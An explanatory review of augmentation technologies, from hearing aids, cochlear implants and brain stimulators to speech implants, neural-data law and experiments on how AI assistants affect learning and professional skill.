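Some devices help people hear things that an unaided healthy ear would miss. The simplest method is beamforming, which combines the signals from several microphones to favour sound from one direction. In tests that the manufacturer Siemens published in 2014, people with hearing loss who wore its beamforming aids understood speech in noise slightly better than people with normal hearing and no device. The advantage depended on the speaker being in front of the wearer.

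Researchers at the University of Washington have built headphones that pick out the voices of people talking with the wearer. People in a conversation tend to take turns, so the software looks for voices that fall silent when the wearer speaks and start when the wearer stops. It then suppresses all other voices. In a 2025 test, 11 participants rated the filtered sound more than twice as highly as the unfiltered sound. The group was small, the headphones were a prototype, and the software would have more trouble following people who often talk over one another.

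The same laboratory's translating headphones, also from 2025, separate several speakers and translate each into English, in a voice like the speaker's own and from that speaker's direction. Their translations scored up to 22 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. At that score, a listener usually gets the gist, but the translation has obvious mistakes. Most users preferred a delay of three to four seconds, because faster translation produced more errors. Apple added live translation to AirPods the same year.

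Not all products on sale have these abilities. In Kim and Thibodeau's 2026 measurements, AirPods in hearing aid mode did little or nothing to reduce steady noise, while the conventional aid cut it by up to 5.5 decibels even with its noise-reduction settings switched off. The test did not cover Apple's separate features for isolating voices.

Companies need no medical authorisation to sell voice isolation or translation to people with normal hearing. When the FDA reviewed Apple's hearing aid software, it examined the earbuds' other functions only to see whether they affected the hearing aid. Shoppers can therefore find trial results for AirPods as a treatment, but Apple has no duty to produce any for their use as an enhancement.

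### Cochlear implants and the Deaf objection

A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve directly instead of amplifying sound. An external processor converts sound into signals and sends them through the skin to electrodes in the inner ear. The FDA approved the first one for adults in 1984 and for children in 1990. The FDA classes cochlear implants, like breast implants, as devices in its highest-risk category.

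Implants have remained a treatment for people with substantial hearing loss. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room, but music and noisy places remain difficult because a couple of dozen electrodes cannot replace thousands of sensory cells. Surgery can also destroy any remaining natural hearing, and a person with normal hearing who took that risk would end up hearing worse. Doctors have nevertheless widened the group they treat, which according to Windmill now includes people with moderate loss or one deaf ear. As implants improve, they become worthwhile for people with more hearing to lose, but they would have to outperform a healthy ear to attract people with normal hearing.

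Many Deaf people see themselves as a linguistic minority rather than as people who need repair, and attribute most of their disadvantages to a society that does not sign. The capital letter marks membership of a community with its own sign languages and culture. The psychologist Harlan Lane argued in the 1990s that doctors had medicalised a difference, and in 1991 the National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of cochlear implants for children. Infants, unlike adults, cannot decline an implant. If implants became nearly universal among deaf children, signing communities would shrink and their remaining members would be more isolated.

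Defenders of implants reply that more than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, so most are not born into Deaf culture. Children also learn to speak much better if they get an implant in their first few years, so waiting until they can decide for themselves would deprive them of much of the benefit. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2002 that some disadvantages would remain however well society accommodated deaf people. Even in a town where everyone signed, a deaf pedestrian could not hear a car coming from behind.

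The reply is a persuasive defence of parents who choose an implant, but it does not show that a Deaf adult who is content without one has anything wrong that needs treatment. In 2000 the National Association of the Deaf accepted implants as one option among several, but still insisted on the value of sign language.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether children with implants should also learn to sign. In 2017 Ann Geers and colleagues followed 97 such children and found that those whose families did not sign had better spoken language. Critics answered that families may keep signing because a child is struggling with speech, which would produce the same pattern. They also pointed out that implants work poorly for some children, who may reach school without being fluent in any language if they have been kept from signing.

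## Brain stimulators and brain implants

Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve, but other devices act on the brain itself. Stimulators send electric current or magnetic fields through the intact skull, and healthy people can buy some of them online. Implants record from the brain or stimulate it from inside, which requires surgery. Only people with certain medical needs can get them, according to *On the Horizon* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.

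### Stimulation through the skull

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a clinician holds a coil against the patient's head. A strong pulse of electricity in the coil creates a rapidly changing magnetic field, which passes through the skull and produces a current that makes nerve cells in the brain underneath fire. A pulse over the area that controls the hand, for example, makes the fingers twitch. Anthony Barker's group in Sheffield introduced the method in 1985 to test nerve pathways. The FDA cleared it for depression in 2008, and later for migraine, obsessive-compulsive disorder and quitting smoking.

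Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) is much weaker. It passes one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, usually for 20 or 30 minutes. Most of the current never reaches the brain. The rest makes brain cells slightly more or less likely to fire, but does not make them fire by itself. A variant called tACS uses alternating current to try to strengthen a brain rhythm of the same frequency.

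A tDCS device needs little more than a battery and two damp sponges, so hobbyists were building their own by the early 2010s. In 2013 a company called foc.us began selling a headset to video gamers. Companies that promised sharper focus or better athletic performance, rather than relief from a disease, generally sold their headsets without medical authorisation. The FDA's lenient policy on low-risk wellness products excludes stimulators meant to improve memory, but the agency has seldom acted against them. The medical ethicist Joseph Fins told MDedge he was concerned about companies marketing brain stimulation as non-medical. When Anna Wexler surveyed 339 home users for a 2018 study, enhancement was a common aim, but many were treating themselves for conditions such as depression.

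Flow Neuroscience launched a home tDCS headset for depression in Europe in 2019 and won FDA approval for it in 2025. One Mind's *Flow Neuroscience* (2026), a promotional profile, reports more than 55,000 users. In Flow's main trial, 174 adults with depression used the headset at home for ten weeks. About 45% of those who received real current recovered, compared with 22% of those who received a sham. However, people in the real-current group were more likely to believe they were receiving real current, which may have influenced how they rated their mood. A German trial published in 2023 found that tDCS gave no advantage to patients already taking antidepressants.

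Some of the technology moved from enhancement to treatment. In 2021 Flow bought Halo Neuroscience, which had sold a stimulation headset to athletes.

### What stimulation does for healthy minds

In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single tDCS sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Critics objected that the analysis left out many results and combined experiments that differed too much. In 2016 Josefien Dedoncker and colleagues analyzed only studies that stimulated one region at the front of the brain, and found that healthy people responded slightly faster but no more accurately.

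Researchers have tested consumer headsets less than laboratory equipment. Laura Steenbergen and colleagues tried one, the foc.us headset, on 24 healthy people and found that it made them less accurate on a test of working memory.

Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) looks more promising. In 2023 Shrey Grover and colleagues combined 102 studies of tACS and found small to moderate improvements in thinking. The same team had earlier stimulated the brains of 150 people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days. Participants remembered more words from either the beginning or the end of a list, depending on the frequency and the area stimulated, and the gains lasted at least a month. Each group in that experiment was small, and laboratories are more likely to publish successes than failures, so the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones.

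Improving one ability may also impair another. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught healthy volunteers an invented set of number symbols while stimulating their brains. Stimulation towards the back of the head helped people learn the symbols but made them worse at using them automatically. Stimulation at the front had the opposite effect. A shopper comparing headsets would miss such a trade-off if the headsets had been tested on only one ability.

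The physical risks appear to be low. *Low intensity transcranial electric stimulation*, by Antal, Bjekić and colleagues, reports no serious harm attributable to the current in more than 300,000 sessions. Mild tingling, headaches and tiredness were common, but people receiving sham stimulation reported them too. According to the guideline, the safety of up to 4 milliamps for up to an hour a day is well established. These figures come mainly from studies with trained staff and screened participants, so they are weaker evidence of safety for someone who guesses where to place the electrodes and uses them every day for years.

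### Creativity first, then depression

Moseley and Fröhlich argued in 2025 that one form of brain stimulation is a counterexample to the claim that enhancements arrive as treatments. Fröhlich had led the relevant experiment at the University of North Carolina. His team gave 20 healthy adults alternating current at 10 cycles per second, the frequency of the brain's natural alpha rhythm, while they completed unfinished drawings in a standard creativity test. Participants scored 7.4% higher on average than when they received sham stimulation. Another 20 people received current at 40 cycles per second and did no better than with the sham, which suggests that the frequency mattered and not just the sensation of being stimulated.

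When the creativity result appeared, Fröhlich was already enrolling patients with major depression or a severe form of premenstrual syndrome (Medical Xpress, 2015). He thought strengthening alpha waves might help people stuck in a pattern of thought, but cautioned that the result did not mean he could treat depression. In 2019 his group reported on 32 patients with depression who had received five daily sessions of real or sham stimulation. Four weeks later, the results of real and sham stimulation did not differ significantly, although more patients on the alpha frequency had improved after two weeks.

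The example shows that researchers can test a technique on healthy people before patients. It is weaker evidence about products, because the creativity study and the depression trial were both research, and nobody had to persuade a regulator that creativity was worth the risk. Basic brain research also usually uses healthy volunteers. A company that wants to sell a stimulator for medical use still has to name an illness, as Flow did.

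Later research on creativity is mixed. In a conference poster, *Using Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation and EEG*, Yilmaz, Rakhmonova and colleagues (2025) again found that stimulation at 10 cycles per second made ideas more original and stimulation at 40 did not. *Noninvasive brain stimulation increases idea generation and originality* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a Chinese experiment in which alpha stimulation towards the back of the head also raised creativity scores. But in *Promoting Creativity Through Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS). A Critical Review*, Lucchiari, Sala and Vanutelli (2018) called the results for direct current "often confusing and inconsistent".

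### Europe's highest risk class

In *The regulation of cognitive enhancement devices* (2014), Hannah Maslen and four colleagues proposed that Europe regulate stimulators sold for enhancement as medical devices. A headset marketed to treat depression had to meet medical standards, while an identical one marketed to improve concentration had to meet only ordinary product safety rules. Both delivered the same current with the same risks, and the line between treatment and enhancement seemed too arbitrary to justify different rules.

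Under their model, regulators would keep only very risky devices off the market. For the rest, they would make sure buyers had accurate information and let them decide whether the benefit was worth the risk, since people value a better memory differently. The law would name the kinds of device it covered, because a general definition of cognitive enhancement could include computer games. Critics of strict rules replied that making headsets harder to buy could lead people to build their own without safety limits.

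The European Union adopted the idea of a list in its Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Annex XVI of the regulation covers six groups of products with no medical purpose, including dermal fillers and brain stimulators. The EU sorts devices into classes from I, the lowest risk, to III, the highest, and European Commission (2022) notes that non-medical stimulators would ordinarily fall into class I. In December 2022 the Commission moved them to class III, which also includes implants for deep brain stimulation. Makers of non-medical stimulators must therefore submit much more evidence to an outside body before selling them.

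Antal (2025) points out in *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* that medical versions generally stay in class IIa or IIb. Maslen and her co-authors had wanted the same rules to apply to a device whatever it was sold for, but a headset sold to improve concentration now faces stricter rules than one sold to treat depression.

A reasonable argument supports that result, similar to the FDA's argument for restricting breast implants in 1992. A healthy buyer has less to gain than a patient from the same risk, and may have no clinician to watch for trouble. The regulation therefore requires Annex XVI products to present no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk. In the European Science-Media Hub's *The use of non-invasive brain stimulation for mental health and more* (2023), the researcher Moritz Maier also recommends strict regulation of brain stimulation for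 enhancement.

But the evidence behind the decision was poor. Six countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, requested the change. *The consequences of the new European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation devices* (Antal, Ganho-Ávila et al., 2024) examines the five papers that the countries cited on stimulators. Four were opinion pieces, including the one by Maslen and her co-authors, and the fifth was an experiment that did not study safety. The Commission's list of possible side effects began with "atypical brain development" and "abnormal patterns of brain activity". Antal and colleagues found nearly the same words in a 2012 essay that only speculated about what badly planned stimulation might do to children. The list also included seizures, but they say there is no documented case of weak electrical stimulation causing one. Some of these critics make or sell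 stimulators, but anyone can check which papers the countries cited.

The Commission published its draft two weeks after receiving the request and took comments for four weeks in August and September. Only four of the 21 responses dealt with stimulators. A Danish neuroscience company that complained to the EU's ombudsman said all four were critical and the draft did not change. The ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found in her November 2023 *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* that the Commission had not checked whether the papers represented recent science. She did not rule on whether class III was correct. The Commission agreed to check, and she closed the case in April 2024.

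The Commission then asked its scientific committee on health risks to review the evidence. The European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation* summarises the committee's preliminary opinion, which was open for public comment until February 2, 2026. The committee found strong evidence that stimulation is safe under professional supervision but little information on non-medical use, and it was concerned about unsupervised use of home-made tDCS devices. The opinion gives each side some support, because it undermines the alarming list of side effects but leaves open how safe the devices are in the setting the law was meant to address.

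It is hard to tell how many headsets the rule has removed from sale, partly because transitional arrangements let some existing products stay on the market until as late as the end of 2029. The clearest complaints come from medicine and research. The Danish company told the ombudsman that ethics boards and the bodies that assess devices had begun citing the Commission's list of risks against medical and research uses. Antal and colleagues report that some ethics committees outside medical institutions had become unwilling to consider stimulation projects.

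The two classes also give companies a reason to find a medical use for their devices. A company that can show its headset has some benefit in depression may find it easier to sell it as a treatment than as a concentration aid, and healthy people may then buy it.

### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and connects them under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. The pulses disrupt abnormal activity in the circuits that control movement, and doctors can adjust or stop them without further surgery. The FDA approved the treatment for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease more broadly in 2002. More than 200,000 people worldwide have had the operation.

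In 2008 surgeons in Toronto reported that stimulating a man's brain to control his appetite had unexpectedly seemed to improve his memory. The current brought back a vivid memory of being in a park with friends decades earlier, and he did better on some memory tests with the stimulator on. The finding led to a treatment trial rather than a product for healthy people. The surgeons and their colleagues implanted electrodes in 42 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, but after a year those who had received stimulation had declined about as much as the others.

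Other researchers have worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that stimulating regions important for memory made 49 such patients remember less. Two years later Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues trained software to recognise the brain activity that preceded forgetting a word, and to stimulate another area only when it detected that activity. The 25 patients in their study recalled about 15% more words. Epilepsy often damages memory, so this improvement may be closer to treatment than to enhancement. No comparable experiment exists in healthy people because it would be unethical to operate on them for the purpose.

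### Turning brain signals into words

A brain-computer interface lets a person control a computer with brain signals. Implanted versions are mainly for people with paralysis. In November 2026 the company Neuralink reported that it had worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Academic researchers had earlier counted 67 people worldwide who had received such implants by the end of 2023. The total is therefore probably over 100 now, still far fewer than the number of people with deep brain stimulators.

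Neuralink's device sits in a hole in the skull. A robot inserts flexible threads carrying about 1,000 electrodes into the brain's surface. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used it to move a cursor and play chess. Most of his threads slipped out of place within weeks of his 2024 operation, but engineers recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software.

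Restoring speech is harder, because the software must distinguish thousands of words. A team at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerves that control muscles. The electrodes record from the area that directs the lips, tongue and throat. The cells there still become active when Harrell tries to speak, but his muscles no longer respond well enough for others to understand him.

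The software measures this activity every few hundredths of a second. A neural network, trained on sentences that Harrell tried to say while reading them from a screen, estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then combines the likely sounds into likely words, much as a phone's dictation software does, and a larger model chooses among the best candidate sentences. A computer reads the chosen sentence aloud in a synthetic version of Harrell's voice, based on recordings from before his illness. Because the signals drift from day to day, the software keeps retraining itself as he uses it.

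Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person meant to say. This rate has fallen quickly, as the results of three teams show.

| Team and year | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
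| UC Davis, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |

An error rate of 25% means one word in four is wrong, and 2.5% means about one in 40. Each row describes a single person. The Stanford and UC Davis participants both had ALS and electrodes that penetrate the brain, while the UC San Francisco participant had been paralysed by a stroke and had electrodes on the brain's surface. The table therefore does not show which method is best. In a later report, Harrell had used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and averaged about 56 words per minute. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes such speeds as approaching natural conversation, which is generous because people usually talk at about 150 words per minute.

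Part of the accuracy comes from the language model, which corrects many misread sounds by choosing words that commonly go together. But it can also turn an unusual sentence into a more ordinary one that the speaker did not mean, so users need a way to reject a sentence before the computer says it.

In the United States, these implants are still experimental. On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is the kind a company uses to seek approval. The trial is for people with ALS (Dent, 2026: *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Neuralink did not announce the trial's size or length. China's regulator had already approved an implant from the company Neuracle in March 2026. It rests on the brain's outer covering and lets people with spinal injuries grasp objects with a powered glove.

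### Plans for healthy customers

The current and planned trials listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss, but the company has ambitions beyond treatment. Vance's *The Merge* describes Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one. In 2025 Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, predicted that an otherwise healthy person would receive its implant within about three or four years. According to Bloomberg, the company told investors in 2025 that it hoped to operate on 20,000 people a year by 2031. That would require either very rapid growth in medical use or customers who are not patients.

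Surgery is the main obstacle, because any operation that puts electrodes in the brain can cause bleeding, infection or seizures. The best long-term safety record for speech and movement implants comes from BrainGate, an academic research programme that reported in 2023 on 14 people with a combined total of more than 12,000 days of use. They had six serious problems related to the device, but none died or became permanently more disabled because of it. The absence of lasting harm in 14 people is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true risk of nearly one in five. A trial the size of LINK may narrow that range, though for people with ALS rather than healthy people.

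A person who cannot speak or move may reasonably accept such a risk to communicate again. A healthy person already talks about twice as fast as the best implant user in the table and can dictate to a computer without an operation. As with cochlear implants, the device would have to outperform a working body before it made sense for someone without a disability. Some companies hope to avoid the problem with interfaces that need less surgery. Merge Labs, whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched in January 2026 to develop devices that read the brain with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue.

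If the FDA approves an implant for paralysis, its usual rules would let a surgeon put it in a healthy person off-label, unless the agency attached special conditions. Surgeons and hospitals would then decide whether to offer the procedure, and they would have strong reasons to refuse while the risk is high and the benefit unproven. Chawla's *From Repair to Augmentation*, a conference abstract, finds the risk of the procedure acceptable in therapeutic studies but identifies unresolved questions about consent and long-term monitoring for enhancement. GAO warned in 2026 that separating medical from augmentative uses of implants would involve subjective value judgements. For example, a memory implant for a person whose recall has declined normally with age would be hard to classify.

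An implant also makes its owner dependent on its manufacturer. *Neurotechnology through the lens of users*, by Ashouri, Weh and colleagues, reports that Second Sight, which made retinal implants, stopped supporting them in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year. Users had almost no help until another company took over the technology in 2023. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) adds that some trial participants had their implants removed because nobody would pay for care after the trial ended. Approval for sale would reduce that problem only if buyers could count on repairs for decades.

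### Who controls brain data

Brain signals can reveal more than a user intends. In 2025 Stanford researchers showed that implants in the speech area could pick up words that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy on sentences from a large vocabulary. The implants also detected numbers when participants counted silently without trying to communicate. To prevent accidental disclosure, the team locked the decoder until the user thought of an unlikely password, which the decoder recognised about 98% of the time. Headsets that record through the scalp pick up much cruder signals, but their makers can collect data from many more people.

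GAO found in 2024 that companies might obtain sensitive brain data without users' understanding or consent, and that privacy law differed from state to state. Colorado became the first state to explicitly protect neural data in April 2024, and California, Montana and Connecticut followed. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it excludes many of the uses a headset maker might have for the data. Chile went further by amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data it had recorded from a former senator's brain.

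UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The Recommendation calls for protection of mental privacy and for explicit consent before employers monitor workers' brains. It also advises against non-therapeutic use by children, whose brains are still developing. It is not binding, so its effect depends on whether countries write its principles into law, as Ashouri and colleagues note.

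Rules on neural data do not limit what a device does with the data once a user agrees to share it. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, argues that systems combining AI with brain recordings could infer a person's mental state, adjust to it and influence it in a continuous loop. The advisers therefore want governments to oversee the whole system, including its models and business practices. They acknowledge that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed.

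What most neural data laws cover also depends on how a company obtains its information. California's law covers measurements of nervous system activity but excludes anything a company infers from other sources. A headset's recording of a distracted user's brain activity is therefore neural data, but a chatbot's inference from the same user's typing that they are distracted is not, even if it is more accurate.

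## AI assistants as aids to thinking, and what the experiments show

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, explain ideas and draft text in ordinary language. People use them to help remember, reason and decide, much as some people use stimulants. Unlike stimulants, assistants work from outside the body, so philosophers disagree about whether they can enhance anyone.

### Whether a tool can enhance its user

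In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller define an enhancement as something that either improves a person's functioning beyond what is normal or gives them an ability that people normally lack. A calculator seems to do neither, because it does the arithmetic for its user without making them better at mathematics. Erler and Müller suspect that AI advisers will often not count as enhancements for the same reason. They propose a broader category, "intellectual augmentation", for anything that improves decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person. This category largely overlaps with cognitive augmentation. On their account, a drug that raised memory above the normal range would be both an augmentation and an enhancement, while a chatbot that helps someone write a better report may be only an augmentation.

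The main challenge to this view is the extended mind thesis, which holds that an object outside the body can become part of a person's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark, one of its originators, sets three conditions. The object must be reliably available and regularly used, its owner must accept what it provides more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to reach. Someone who carries an assistant everywhere and always trusts its advice might meet all three, and improving the assistant would then improve that person's mind. Erler and Müller note that the thesis is controversial. The second condition is also awkward for tools that make mistakes, because a person who accepts answers automatically will not catch the wrong ones.

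A simpler reply to the calculator argument is that tools can change the people who use them. A student may understand algebra better after an assistant explains it, or get worse at algebra after months of copying answers. Researchers can look for either change by testing people after the tool is taken away. If the benefit disappears, the tool may still have been an enhancement, since a stimulant's effect also ends when the drug wears off.

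### Disability aids and general products

Several older aids to reading and writing followed the usual course from treatment to general use. In 1976 the inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced a machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people. In the 1980s, word-prediction programs saved keystrokes for people who had difficulty typing, including the physicist Stephen Hawking. Phones now offer both features to everyone. Dictation has more mixed origins. Much early speech-recognition research was meant for office or military use, but people who could not type were among the first to rely on dictation software in the 1990s.

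Chat assistants moved in the opposite direction, from consumer product to health use, as AirPods did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general product. People with dyslexia then found that such assistants could correct their spelling and simplify dense text, and people with ADHD used them to break large tasks into small steps. Many users also ask about symptoms and test results. Language models are also part of experimental treatments, such as implants that turn a paralysed person's brain signals into words.

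*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users. People of college age send almost half of its messages, and over a quarter of the messages they send are for learning. The leading assistants have free versions, and a standard subscription costs about $20 a month. That subscription now includes personal agents, which can send email or make purchases through the user's connected accounts. Adults need no prescription or professional fitting to use these tools, and the main restrictions are bans by employers and examination boards.

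### How much people gain while using AI

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested who gains most from AI assistance. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss that described a business problem. Participants had to study several sources of information and write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

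The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. The gap between the groups shrank by three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. More educated people kept a small lead partly because they used the assistant more effectively, for example by writing more detailed requests.

These are very large effects. On a similar scale, a single dose of methylphenidate improves healthy adults' scores on mental tests by about 0.2. The comparison overstates the assistant's benefit, however, because participants could submit text that it had written, whereas a person on methylphenidate still does all the work. The assistant also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers while helping both groups, whereas Bowman and colleagues found that stimulants narrowed it mainly by making the best performers worse.

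Cruces and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of workers by Noy and Zhang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues. These studies used weaker models than those now on sale, so they may understate what workers would gain today.

| Study | Workers | Average gain with AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals with degrees | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, in less time | Weaker performers |
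| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents (30% to 34%) |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | Weaker performers (43%, against 17% for the top half) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |

AI sometimes helps stronger performers more than weaker ones. Daniotti and colleagues analyzed data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and found no average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained, but those who had been doing badly did worse. One likely reason is that entrepreneurs have to judge which advice suits their business, whereas the materials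 in the Argentine experiment contained everything participants needed to solve the problem.

### What remains when the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that even a short session with an assistant can leave people worse at working alone. In their first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group could consult GPT-5, which the researchers had given the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

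That experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the unaided group but only six from the AI group, where weak participants could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers screened everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

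The harm in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people who ask for answers may be less willing to try. Participants had little reason to try hard, since their pay did not depend on getting the problems right.

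Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in half the sessions, with ChatGPT (the 2024 model GPT-4o) already open on the screen, but not in the other half. All the students then took a test without help. Those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays than the others when neither group used AI.

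How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. Most users had it explain things, and they kept their advantage. The 9% who had it write for them submitted better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later. The fixed study time may also have favoured AI. Students who wrote for less time spent longer reading and searching, whereas at home they might have finished early.

The Argentine experiment falls between these two. After the main task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the cause of the business problem and recall some details. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated ones did slightly better. Those who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task regardless of how much effort they made, but those who had also worked hard did much better on the follow-up.

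Results from other kinds of work are also mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who could use AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the drafts.

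Good results with AI can also hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The difference may partly reflect who chose to ask for help. But people's scores with AI consistently overstated how well they did without it, so a teacher or manager who sees only assisted work could easily misjudge their skill.

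### A tutor that withholds the answer

The best evidence that the design of an assistant matters comes from an earlier experiment with a weaker model, GPT-4. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with an ordinary chatbot, with a guarded tutor, or with only their books and notes. They gave the guarded tutor the solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

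During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students with only books, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, a difference of about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The tutor group did about as well as the books-only group, so the guarded tutor largely removed the harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

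An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why the ordinary chatbot did harm. Many students asked it for the answer, which let them finish a problem without learning how to solve it. The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to have been the main cause, although it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but their reliability also makes copying from them more tempting. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Soldiers on Benzedrine similarly overrated their own performance.

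An AI tutor that coaches students instead of giving answers helps only if students talk to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Struggling students in randomly chosen grades were assigned to practise mathematics on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, an AI tutor of this kind. Those in other grades had their usual remedial lessons, some of which used software without an AI tutor. The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

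Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. The typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The programme cost about $15 per student a year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand, so even a small gain may be good value. But the trial shows how hard it is to design an AI tutor that helps students learn, since many ignore an assistant that won't give them answers, and one that does lets them avoid the work.

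AI tutoring can work well when students take part in it. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, learned about as much from that year's AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, as from human tutors. Together with the Tennessee trial, this suggests that whether students ask for explanations now limits AI tutoring in ordinary schools more than the quality of those explanations does.

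### Endoscopists before and after AI

Students who rely on a tool to do a task may fail to acquire the skill, and experienced professionals who do so can lose a skill they already have, which is called deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the video, then used it for some procedures and not others, depending on the date. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived,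 and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the two groups differed somewhat. The researchers adjusted for several differences but could have missed others. They also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell too, but that drop could have been chance.

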